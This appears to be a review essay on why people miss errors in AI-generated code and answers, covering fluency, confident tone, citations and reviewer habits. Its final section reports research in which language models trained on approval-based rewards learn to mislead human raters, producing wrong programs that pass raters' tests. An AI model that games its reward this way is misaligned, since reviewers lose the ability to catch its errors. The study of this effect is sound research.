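Working developers report much the same habits. In a survey by Latif and colleagues, only 25 percent said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it, while 45 percent read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and the rest skimmed it or ran it straight away. Those who more often accepted code because it "looks right" also reported accepting more code that turned out to have bugs (a correlation of 0.66). Both measures were self-reported, so the correlation may partly reflect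 how self-critical the developers were. About half of those with at least eight years' experience reported reading thoroughly, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, although more reading should help.

### Did people swap questions, or fail to find the fault?

Comparing clauses is much like attribute substitution, because it replaces the question of whether the assertion holds for every permitted input with the easier question of whether each phrase in the description has a counterpart in the code. The two questions have the same answer when a clause is missing, but their answers can differ when every clause is present and one is subtly wrong.

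The high confidence and quick acceptance fit this idea, and so do the results for individual functions. Three-quarters of participants caught the faulty assertion about three whole numbers, which didn't require the numbers to be whole. Few caught the two assertions that mishandled repeated values, where every phrase of the description seems to have a matching part in the assertion.

But a careful person who never replaced the target question with an easier one could make the same mistakes. A programmer who looks for a counterexample, finds none and accepts the assertion has worked on the target question throughout. Suppose that programmers who found no real fault in an incorrect assertion still rejected it 26.1 percent of the time for mistaken reasons, the same rate at which they rejected correct assertions. Then only about 31 percent of programmers would need to find the real fault to produce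 the observed rejection rate of 49.0 percent. On that assumption, the difficulty of the search is enough to explain the asymmetry without any shortcut.

A difficult search would also explain the times, because a programmer who suspects a fault has to work through an example to confirm it. This explanation also fits older evidence. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) found that people often missed misinformation in ChatGPT's programming answers when they couldn't readily check them, for instance because checking meant running code or reading long documentation.

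Failure to find a counterexample does not easily explain the bracket function result, because 82 percent of participants rejected a correct assertion, for which no counterexample exists. Participants could have rejected it if they compared its clauses with the description and the two looked different. Researchers could test the two explanations by rewriting a faulty assertion so that it no longer echoes the description but its fault is just as hard to find. Acceptance should fall if people judge by resemblance and stay about the same if they fail to find the counterexample.

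Most of the assertions in Kaufman and Murali's study came with a comment explaining them in plain English. The researchers had predicted, before collecting the data, that such comments would help, but even those that matched the assertion exactly produced no significant gain in accuracy. People also spent longer on the task with these matching comments (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 when there was no comment). This suggests that reading the code was not the programmers' main problem, since an accurate explanation should have made that easier.

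Incomplete comments may have made participants' judgments worse. For example, one comment on the common-elements function said that the result is sorted and that its elements appear in both lists, but not that they are unique. Participants who saw incomplete comments were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who saw no comment, but were more confident (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). Their accuracy was significantly lower than that of participants who saw exact comments (p = .037), but not than that of participants who saw no comment. The researchers didn't adjust for the number of comparisons they made, so the result is worth replicating before anyone relies on it. One possible explanation is that a vague comment is easy to match with a description, and people may mistake the match for understanding.

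### Warning and paying business users

Kaufman and Murali's participants earned a $12 gift card however well they judged, so some may not have bothered to check carefully. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave people more reason to try. They asked ten marketing and sales professionals who had never worked in programming or data science to find shortcomings in eight AI analyses of sales data from an imaginary television company. The participants read a plain-English account of the method and results instead of the code. The researchers had checked this account against the code.

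A highlighted note with every task warned that the AI often made mistakes and that some could be hard to notice. The ten participants had to restate the method in their own words, and the three who did best earned a $6 bonus on top of their $8 pay. Even so, every flaw was missed by at least one participant, and some that could have led to bad business decisions were missed by all ten.

Noticing many of these flaws required no technical knowledge. One task asked how much sales would rise with the best price between $800 and $1,200, and half the participants noticed that the AI tested only $1,000. In another, the AI looked for ways to increase sales but never considered spending more on advertising than the company had spent before, and nobody objected. Most participants failed to notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which anyone in marketing knows can affect sales.

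Some participants seem to have judged the general approach rather than the details. One marketing associate praised the idea of "pitting two models against each other" and found no obvious deficiency, although the analysis reported its accuracy as about 134 million, a figure a manager could hardly interpret. That resembles substitution, but Virk and Liu also saw signs that people struggled to apply their knowledge in an unfamiliar technical setting, or weren't interested enough to try.

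In a second survey, with 18 new participants, Virk and Liu broke each account into separate steps. Eight of nine people now noticed the problem with the single price. When the researchers also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine noticed it, perhaps because the alternatives distracted them with technical detail. But on four other tasks, the people who saw alternatives found the most flaws. The groups were too small to show which format works better.

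The study makes it less likely that misplaced trust or a lack of incentive fully explains missed errors, but it can't show how much the warning and bonus helped because every participant received both. It also can't separate skill at finding errors from a tendency to object, since every analysis had at least one flaw and a participant who objected to everything would have looked like an excellent reviewer. At least one participant objected mistakenly, thinking that more of the data should be used to test a model than to train it.

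### Ninety biases in fifteen categories

People who work with AI may go wrong in many ways besides substitution. In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tried to catalogue them. They collected 239 biases from a review of software research and from Wikipedia's list. With help from a cognitive psychologist, they removed duplicates and biases that seemed irrelevant, such as seeing faces in random patterns, and set aside 63 as heuristics, logical fallacies or other effects. They sorted the remaining 90 into 15 categories.

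The researchers then watched seven students and seven professional developers work on their own projects for an hour each while thinking aloud. They divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code or writing a prompt, and labelled each with any biases they thought it showed. They judged 48.8 percent of all actions to be biased. The share was 56.4 percent for the 808 actions that involved a language model, and the paper's counts imply 43.7 percent for the rest.

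The most common category among actions involving a model was instant gratification, which covers accepting code because it runs now despite likely trouble later. Suggester preference, which includes automation bias, was second. One developer who "did not want to deal with HTML" asked ChatGPT for a Python version and pasted it in without review. When it failed, he did the same with another AI tool until something ran without errors, seven minutes later.

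These percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted as bias. They included thanking a chatbot, as a sign of treating it like a person, and nobody independently checked whether the "biased" actions were mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recorded which actions developers later undid or discarded. Among actions involving a model, developers reversed those labelled biased about as often as the others (29.8 percent versus about 29 percent, the latter inferred from the counts), although they reversed 43 percent of the actions labelled as fixation on an initial idea. Reversals are a poor measure of missed errors, because developers don't undo errors they never notice.

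The study also doesn't show that AI increased bias overall. When Zhou and colleagues also applied categories from earlier research on programming without language models, they found bias in 47.1 percent of actions, compared with 45.7 percent in the earlier research. Developers chose when to use a model, so they may have used one for tasks where they were already inclined to cut corners.

One of the older categories covers choices based on appearance, which is close to judging code by a surface cue. It accounted for only 10 of the 2,013 actions. Such choices may be rare, or observers may be unable to tell when neat code has swayed someone who doesn't say so.

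### Insecure code and misplaced confidence

Experiments with and without an AI assistant are better suited to showing what AI changes. An influential early one is by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*. They gave 47 people, mostly students, five programming tasks involving security. Thirty-three had an assistant based on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the internet. On four of the tasks, the group with the assistant produced fewer secure solutions:

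| Task | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files in one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

Results on the fifth task were mixed. On every task, people with the assistant rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than people without it rated theirs. Among those with the assistant, people whose solutions were insecure trusted it more. On the folder task, their average trust was 4.0 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for people whose solutions were secure.

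One participant working on the digital signature seems to have replaced the question of whether the code was secure with the easier question of whether it worked. The participant took the assistant's code, added a missing library, wrote tests to check it and submitted it when it passed. The code worked but wasn't secure. A lack of knowledge would explain this equally well, because someone who has never heard of the weakness can't test for it.

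The comparison involves so few people that each person in the group without AI accounts for 7 percentage points. When Perry and colleagues adjusted for participants' backgrounds and the number of tests, the assistant had no statistically significant effect on any single task, and its effect across all five tasks fell just short of significance (p = .056).

Later studies have not confirmed that AI assistants generally make code less secure. In Jost, Horstmann and colleagues' *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), 159 developers built part of a website without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. Working solutions had average security scores of 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid version, but the differences weren't statistically significant. The paper also describes two earlier experiments.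 In one by Sandoval and colleagues with 58 students, those with an assistant made security errors at a rate no more than 10 percent higher than those without one. In the other, by Asare and colleagues, using an assistant was associated with more secure code on the harder of two problems.

The finding of overconfidence has held up better, but developers seem to be overconfident without AI too. Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, asked 44 professional developers to complete two security tasks, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the harder task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, even though the developers knew that the researchers would assess security. Most developers said they had solved the tasks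 securely. They said their code was insecure in only three of the 44 responses with Copilot and eight without it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Unlike Kaufman and Murali, Jost and colleagues found that people with more programming experience did better. Several experienced participants said they relied on their own knowledge to check Gemini's suggestions. Another participant trusted the code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to tell whether it was insecure.

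## Why does fluent, polished output seem correct?

A reviewer can tell at once how easily code reads, but may struggle to tell whether it is correct. Psychologists call this ease processing fluency, and people sometimes take it as a sign of truth. The evidence for this is strong only when the ease comes from having seen a statement before, and much weaker when it comes from the statement's appearance. Relying on polish can be reasonable if polished output is correct much more often than unpolished output, but AI tools may have narrowed that difference.

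The function below does the same job as the tidy number-comparing function that mishandles repeated values:

```python
def f(l, t):
    for i in range(len(l)):
        for j in range(i):
            if abs(l[i]-l[j])<t: return True
    return False
```

This function is hard to read because the names explain nothing and the reader has to work out that *i* and *j* are positions in the list. But because it identifies entries by position, it checks every pair of separate entries and correctly returns "yes" for [1.0, 1.0] with a threshold of 0.5, where the tidy version returns "no". A reviewer who chose the more readable version would therefore choose the faulty one.

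### Ease as a sign of truth

People can judge a claim by whether it fits what they already know, is consistent, has supporting evidence, is accepted by others and comes from a credible source. According to *Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018), they can apply each test by examining the relevant details, which takes effort, or by relying on how easily they take the claim in. Relying on ease is a form of attribute substitution, and a claim that is easy to take in is more likely to pass each of the five tests.

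In an early experiment, reported in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* (1999), Reber and Schwarz varied only the colour of the text. They showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen, some in clearly visible blue or red and others in fainter colours such as yellow. Students judged the clearly visible statements true more often, but the effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations.

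The effect may also be fragile. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) tried to replicate a related 2008 finding that a statement seems truer when it is unexpectedly easy to read after several faint ones. In their two online experiments, participants read high-contrast statements faster, so the change in colour made reading easier. But neither the contrast nor the unexpected switch affected which statements they judged true. When Aktepe and Heck combined their results with those of published studies, the effect of colour looked less robust than psychologists had thought.

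Repetition has a larger and more reliable effect. In a typical experiment, people read a list of trivia statements and later judge the truth of a mix of old and new ones. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 such studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature. After they corrected for this, repetition still raised judged truth by 0.37 standard deviations, with no reliable difference between true and false statements.

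Fluency is the leading explanation for why repeated statements seem truer. People process a statement more easily the second time, and this ease makes it seem true. Ye and colleagues describe a rival account, in which repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, making the claim seem more coherent. If that account is right, findings about repetition may not carry over to neat formatting, which adds no such links.

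The effect depended heavily on what people did when they first saw a statement. It was 0.47 standard deviations when they only read it and 0.42 when they did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was. When they judged whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10, which was not clearly different from zero. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference. If the same holds for code, reviewers should ask whether a function is correct the first time they read it, before it becomes familiar.

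Repetition also makes people surer of their judgements. Stump, Voss and Rummel (2024), in *The illusory certainty*, analysed more than 29,000 judgements from 247 people, who marked statements as true or false and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Ten minutes after the first reading, average confidence was 0.62 to 0.75 points higher for repeated statements than for new ones. After a week, it was 0.15 to 0.30 points higher. Whether the statements were true made no difference. A developer who reads the same claim in an AI tool's chat window, a code comment and the pull request summary may grow more confident without having checked anything.

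### Hard-to-read type doesn't improve reasoning

Adam Alter and colleagues reported in 2007 that people think more carefully when text is harder to read. They gave 40 Princeton students three puzzles with tempting wrong answers, including the bat-and-ball problem. Students who read the puzzles in a hard-to-read font solved 2.45 on average, compared with 1.90 for those who read them in a normal font (p = .03). Alter and colleagues suggested that students mistook the difficulty of reading the puzzles for difficulty in solving them, and so thought harder. Kahneman cited the experiment in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, and it became well known.

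*Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled data from the original experiment and 16 attempts to repeat it, with 7,367 participants in all. People solved an average of 1.43 puzzles in the normal font and 1.42 in the hard-to-read one. Only the original experiment found a significant benefit from the hard-to-read font.

The benefit of the hard-to-read font came entirely from one puzzle: if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? (The answer is 5 minutes, but 100 comes to mind first.) Sixteen of the 20 students with the hard-to-read font solved it, compared with 4 of the 20 with the normal font. In a separate sample of 300 Princeton students, half solved it, so the normal-font group in the original experiment probably did unusually badly by chance. If half of that group had solved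 the puzzle, the p-value would have been .36. Even in the original experiment, the hard-to-read font didn't help with the bat-and-ball problem.

In the four studies that also measured time, people took about 53 seconds with the hard-to-read font and 50 seconds with the normal one, but the extra time did not lead to better answers. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit for people who were capable of solving the puzzles. In two of the experiments, participants could revise their answers after learning that the tempting ones were wrong, and 2,145 of them then got all three right. Before the hint, these people had averaged 2.46 out of 3 with the normal font and 2.45 with the hard-to-read one. Some of them had needed to be told that a particular answer was wrong, and the hard-to-read font did not have the same effect.

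Hard-to-read type may do more for memory, and Meyer and colleagues thought the evidence tended to support this. But in *Disfluent Difficulties Are Not Desirable Difficulties*, Taylor, Sanson and colleagues found no memory benefit from Sans Forgetica, a typeface designed to help people remember what they read.

These failures make it unlikely that a team would catch more faults by making its code harder to read. They don't refute the idea that easy reading makes a claim seem true, which is a separate question from whether hard reading improves reasoning.

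### When polish is evidence of correctness

Ease of reading can be a reasonable guide to quality. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* points out that a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one, so ease can reflect quality as well as irrelevant influences such as repetition.

People also seem to learn how far to trust fluency. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports three experiments on the idea that people rely on fluency because, in their experience, fluent statements tend to be true. After a learning phase in which easy-to-process statements tended to be false, participants judged such statements true less often than harder ones. People who had learned to distrust high-contrast text also distrusted statements they had seen before, so the learning carried over from one source of fluency to another.

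Experienced programmers may have learned in the same way that polished code is usually sound, but they learned it from code that people wrote. A calculation with invented figures shows how the lesson could stop working. Suppose that 70 percent of functions are correct, whether a person or an AI system wrote them. Among human-written functions, 80 percent of the correct ones and 30 percent of the incorrect ones are polished. Among AI-written functions, the figures are 97 and 94 percent. Out of 1,000 functions of each kind, a reviewer would then see:

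| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Polished and correct | 560 | 679 |
| Polished and incorrect | 90 | 282 |
| Unpolished and correct | 140 | 21 |
| Unpolished and incorrect | 210 | 18 |
| Chance that a polished function is correct | 86% | 71% |
| Chance that an unpolished function is correct | 40% | 54% |

Polish raises the chance that a human-written function is correct from 70 to 86 percent. For AI-written code it barely moves, from 70 to 71 percent. The general rule, known as Bayes' theorem, is easiest to see with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

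odds after seeing polish = odds before × (share of correct code that is polished ÷ share of incorrect code that is polished)

The odds start at 70 to 30, or about 2.33. For human-written code, the ratio in brackets is 0.80 ÷ 0.30, or 2.67, and the odds rise to 6.2. For AI-written code, the ratio is 0.97 ÷ 0.94, or 1.03, and the odds rise only to 2.4. A surface cue is informative to the extent that this ratio differs from 1, regardless of how common the cue is overall.

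A reviewer who approves every polished function and rejects the rest would approve 30 percent of incorrect human-written functions but 94 percent of incorrect AI-written ones. On the AI-written code, their overall accuracy would be 69.7 percent, slightly worse than if they had approved everything unread. If they still expected polish to predict correctness as well as it does in human code, they would also give a polished AI function an 86 percent chance of being correct, which is 15 percentage points too high.

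This argument doesn't depend on AI-written code being worse. Suppose 95 percent of an AI tool's functions were correct and the other figures stayed the same. A polished function would then also be correct about 95 percent of the time, so a reviewer would have good reason to be confident in it. But that confidence should be based on the tool's record, because the polish would add almost no evidence that the function is correct.

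Some kinds of polish had stopped being useful evidence of quality before AI tools arrived. Many teams run automatic formatters, which give all code the same spacing and line breaks even if its logic is faulty. Good names, sensible structure and helpful comments still took a programmer some thought, but AI tools now produce these easily too.

Spinellis (2026) argues in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that a language model builds code from likely continuations, so the result looks plausible even when it is faulty. He thinks reviewers can often catch human programmers' many kinds of mistakes, such as slips and misunderstandings, by thinking about the problem differently. He also argues that programmers working without AI have to understand unfamiliar code before they can change it successfully. When an AI tool makes the change and it passes the automatic tests, nothing forces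 the reviewer to understand the code. If the code reads easily, they may believe they understand it when they don't.

Spinellis offers no measurements, and people also write plausible code with subtle faults. To test the argument, researchers would need to know how often correct and incorrect AI-written code is polished. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, an older study by Samia Kabir and colleagues, offers some clues. It compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help one another, with answers from people. Ninety-eight percent of ChatGPT's code examples had valid syntax, meaning that they followed the grammar of the programming language, but many had faulty logic. Valid syntax can do little to distinguish good code from bad when nearly all code has it.

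Length may have been a more informative, though still weak, sign of correctness in this sample, because answers to popular and older questions were both wordier and less often wrong than answers to other questions. Perhaps the model had been trained on more text about familiar topics. Within a single topic, the longer of two answers might have been no more reliable.

These results come from GPT-3.5 and don't settle whether style predicts correctness in current AI-written code. In a direct test, programmers could rate the style of many AI-written functions without judging whether they work, and researchers could then test each function thoroughly. They would need several solutions to every task. Otherwise, polish might appear to predict correctness only because models write tidier and more correct code for easy tasks.

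### Confident tone and long explanations

Researchers have studied written answers more closely than code. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, whose error rates are now mainly of historical interest, but people's reactions to tone and length may have changed less.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. People recruited online then marked any errors. Their instructions told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves and found far more factual errors:

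| Tone | Outputs that recruits marked as factually wrong | Outputs that researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The recruits marked the fewest errors in the assertive outputs, where the researchers had found the most. Even if every output the recruits marked was wrong, they caught only about 9 percent of the faulty assertive outputs, compared with 57 percent of the faulty cautious ones.

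Tone may not explain the whole difference. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter and made fewer factual claims, so they were probably easier to check. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, and they describe their markings as a useful estimate rather than a strictly unbiased one.

Hosking and colleagues also varied how complex the language was, and their results suggest that not every impressive feature misleads. They counted factual errors in 18.6 percent of the outputs in complex language, compared with 25.0 percent of those in simple language. Complex language was therefore a mildly useful sign of accuracy in this sample, while an assertive tone was a misleading one.

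Programmers in Kabir and colleagues' user study also had trouble with well-phrased answers. The 12 participants compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones and failed to recognise incorrect answers 39 percent of the time, even though they could search the web and run the code. Seven said ChatGPT's logical explanations and thorough, readable solutions had made them believe a wrong answer. Six blamed their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant link between expertise in a topic and missed errors.

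Participants still preferred the human answer 65 percent of the time and rated the human answers as more correct on average (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5), so good prose alone didn't determine their judgments. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77 percent of the time. That figure also depends on how many of ChatGPT's answers in the experiment were wrong, so it doesn't prove that the wrong answers were especially attractive.

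In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, Kabir and colleagues found differences that could affect trust. ChatGPT's answers used more confident and analytical language, while human answers were more casual and mentioned risks more often. A warning about side effects makes an answer less reassuring, but programmers often need that information.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers have to vary it while keeping the answer the same. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this in one set of experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a study with 301 people. Participants saw a model's answers to academic or trivia questions and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically about 60 to 115 words), some with a short one (about 25 to 35 words), and others with only a statement such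 as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant would rate a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one averaged 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The evidence favoured no real difference between long explanations and the bare statement.

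Most participants lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so they had little besides the explanation to judge them by. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves, they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. A specialist might use a long explanation differently, since it contains more claims to check. Separate evidence addresses whether explanations help people review code.

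People were also much less confident when the model's explanation began with "I am not sure". Steyvers and colleagues tested whether tone could become a more useful cue. They measured each model's internal confidence using the probability it gave to its answer. This measure separated right answers from wrong ones much better than people did when they read the models' ordinary explanations (0.75 to 0.78 on the same scale, compared with about 0.60). In the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates were closer to the truth and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

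As in the calculation about polish, a confident tone is useful only when it varies with the model's chance of being right. That variation gave people a better idea of when to doubt the model, but their own answers were no more accurate, presumably because they didn't know what to put in place of an answer they doubted.

### Citations, votes and chatbot rankings

Citations ought to be a better cue than tone because readers can check them, but a reader who doesn't follow the link sees only that a citation is there. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studied how citations relate to people's preferences among chatbots that search the web. Visitors to a public website asked their own questions, saw answers from two unnamed models and could vote for the answer they preferred. In seven weeks, the researchers collected more than 24,000 conversations and 12,000 votes.

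Public rankings of chatbots often turn such votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from head-to-head results. Each chatbot has a score, and the difference between two scores gives the odds that one will beat the other. Miroyan and colleagues followed a 2024 method by Tianle Li that adds features of the answers to the model:

log odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B + *β* × (difference in the feature)

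*β* measures how strongly a feature of an answer, such as its length or number of citations, is associated with winning votes. The researchers put differences in these features on a common scale. For length, *β* was 0.334, so if two chatbots had equal scores, an answer one unit longer on this scale would win about 58 percent of the time. Length mattered less than half as much for simple factual questions, where a long answer is more of a nuisance.

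Miroyan and colleagues also used a language model to label whether each cited page in a sample of about 800 conversations supported the claim attached to it. The *β* was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. One extra unit of either would raise an even chance of winning to about 57 percent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with votes.

Visitors apparently gave nearly as much credit for irrelevant citations as for relevant ones, which is consistent with judging by the presence of a link. But these are correlations, and chatbots that cite many pages may also write better answers in ways the model doesn't account for. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were also related closely enough to the topic that a reader might have found them useful. In addition, visitors voted for the answer they preferred and were not asked whether its claims were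 true.

The same equation can be used to adjust a ranking for style. Suppose one chatbot beats another in 60 percent of votes and its answers are always one unit longer. The log odds of a 60 percent chance are 0.405. Subtracting the 0.334 associated with length leaves 0.071, or a 52 percent chance of winning when the answers are equally long.

An adjusted ranking still measures preference. It corrects only for the features that researchers thought to include, and a false statement in a short, plain answer can still win votes. The adjustment may also correct too much. If a chatbot's answers are longer because they cover unusual cases that its rival leaves out, people may have good reason to prefer them, but the adjustment would count part of that advantage as style.

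### Liking good style is not the same as inferring correctness

It is reasonable to want readable code, because programmers have to change code long after its approval and are more likely to do so safely if they can follow it. A team could sensibly reject the function *f* until its author chose better names, even though the function is correct. But it would be a mistake to judge whether the function is correct by how tidy the code looks.

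Studies of preferences can blur this distinction. In *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023), researchers compared ChatGPT's answers to 130 Stack Overflow questions with human ones and preferred ChatGPT's in 97 cases. They had concluded that none of the answers was fundamentally wrong, so they chose mainly by how readable, thorough and informative each answer was, which is reasonable when both answers are right.

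Choosing the more clearly written of two answers works only if both are right. Kabir and colleagues found incorrect information in 52 percent of the ChatGPT answers they examined. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the other study's results, because the two studies used different questions and an answer can contain a false statement without being fundamentally wrong. Someone who plans to use the code can safely prefer the clearer answer after checking both carefully, but relying on clarity instead of checking can lead them to use faulty code.

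Readability may also make checking easier. In the tidy number-comparing function, the faulty condition is on its own line, so a reviewer who wonders about repeated values can find it in seconds. The same fault would take longer to find in tangled code with single-letter names. Polish could therefore make faults easier to see while also making reviewers less inclined to look for them.

An experiment could test whether polish mainly helps people check code or mainly reassures them. Reviewers would decide whether to approve polished and messy versions of a faulty function, and would point out any fault they found. If polish mainly helps them check, more should identify the real fault in the polished version than in the messy one. If it mainly reassures them, more should approve the polished version without finding a fault.

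People find it hard to judge style and correctness independently, even when asked about each separately. Hosking and colleagues included some outputs that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch should have lowered scores for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the instructions told people to judge facts regardless of the request. People nevertheless marked more factual errors in the mismatched outputs. The researchers suspect that people formed an overall impression early and that it influenced their other judgements.

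The order of the questions may make some difference. In the same study, some people gave only an overall score, while others first worked through a list of possible errors. The second group's overall scores were more closely related to the errors, for almost every type of error.

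## Does training AI on human approval make its errors harder to spot?

Developers train AI models partly on people's judgements of their output. If those people rely on a shortcut, training can teach a model to satisfy it, and the errors that remain will tend to be ones that people miss. The best-known experiment on this found a large effect in two small models, but flaws in its set-up undermine part of the result. Replacing human raters with automatic tests removes the influence of the raters' shortcuts, but a model can still earn a reward for code that fails in cases the tests don't cover.

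### How a rater's shortcut becomes a training goal

A newly built language model only continues text. Developers turn it into a useful assistant with further training, which often includes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A textbook on the method, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), suggests that the most convincing way to understand its effect is to look at changes in style. The process usually has three steps:

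1. People rate outputs or choose the better of two, often within a few minutes.
2. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those ratings, because asking a person about every output would cost too much.
3. The original model produces many outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three measures of an output. True correctness is whether it is right, human approval is whether a person with limited time judges it to be right, and the training reward is the automatic score that stands in for that person. Only the reward directly shapes the model. The two number-comparing functions from earlier show how the measures can come apart:

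| | Tidy function that mishandles repeated values | Messy function that works |
|---|---|---|
| True correctness | Wrong | Right |
| Approval from a hurried rater who judges by tidiness | Yes | No |
| Reward that imitates this rater | High | Low |
| Reward for passing two ordinary tests | Full | Full |

Training on the first kind of reward would favour the faulty function, while training on the second would favour neither function. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises the reward without improving what developers want. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training makes whatever scored well more common.

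Training on human approval can make the remaining errors harder to spot, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a model writes 100 wrong programs and raters catch 70 of them, so the false acceptance rate is 30 percent. Training then changes 60 of those 70 so that they satisfy the raters. If the 60 are still wrong, raters now accept 90 of the 100 wrong programs, and the rate rises to 90 percent. If the 60 are now correct, 40 wrong programs remain and raters accept 30 of them, so the rate rises to 75 percent even though raters accept no more wrong programs than before. A higher false acceptance rate is therefore a concern mainly when correctness has not improved.

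### An experiment with ten programmers

Wen and colleagues trained two models with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) each, which is small by current standards. One model wrote solutions to problems from APPS, a collection of programming challenges with an average of 34 tests each. They counted a program as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem.

The researchers didn't have enough human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they ran a pilot study of how people judged programs. Raters often wrote simple tests, about 2.4 per program. To imitate this, the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest APPS tests for its problem, meaning the two that the model's programs had passed most often before this training.

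Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python, then judged programs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. A verdict given with full confidence earned them $9 if it was correct and $1 if it was wrong, so they had a reason to be careful.

The other model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Then 35 people had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The researchers trained this model in two ways, once with a reward model based on judgements of similar arguments and once with a reward model based on votes from a public chatbot-ranking site.

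| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, chatbot votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

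Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the false acceptance rates only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increases don't come from a change in which problems it failed.

### What the raters checked instead

The simulated programming reward replaced the question of whether a program was correct with the easier one of whether it passed two simple tests. It approximated the raters' judgments fairly well. Their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the reward, close to the 0.63 between one rater and another, but only 0.49 with correctness as measured by the full set of tests.

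The trained model's wrong programs were less readable, so polish doesn't explain why raters approved more of its programs. The wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one part of the job) and more complicated branching. Raters who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote, but afterwards some wrong programs passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8 percent of the APPS tests, compared with 58.3 percent for the earlier model's program. The rater recognized that the earlier program was wrong but approved the worse one, which had passed every test the rater wrote.

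The trained model also avoided some mistakes that raters knew to look for. In one problem, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program looked back one or two places in the queue without checking that anyone was there, and a rater quickly spotted the fault. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious fault and passed all five of the rater's tests.

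Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. They spent an average of 558 seconds on each program, up from 540, and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Most of the additional wrong approvals came with 75 percent confidence rather than 100 percent, so raters may have known that their checks were incomplete. That looks more like a deliberate compromise under time pressure than substituting an easier judgment without noticing. But a model trained on a reward that imitates raters would learn the same thing either way.

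### How much of the result holds up

Nine of the ten programming raters made more errors after the model was trained, but the sample was small and the average increase was only just statistically significant (p = .049). More importantly, the programming reward used no human ratings. It came from two simple tests, which can be seen as a model of a hurried rater but also as a weak test suite. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary RLHF, which uses ratings collected from people, would have the same effect on code.

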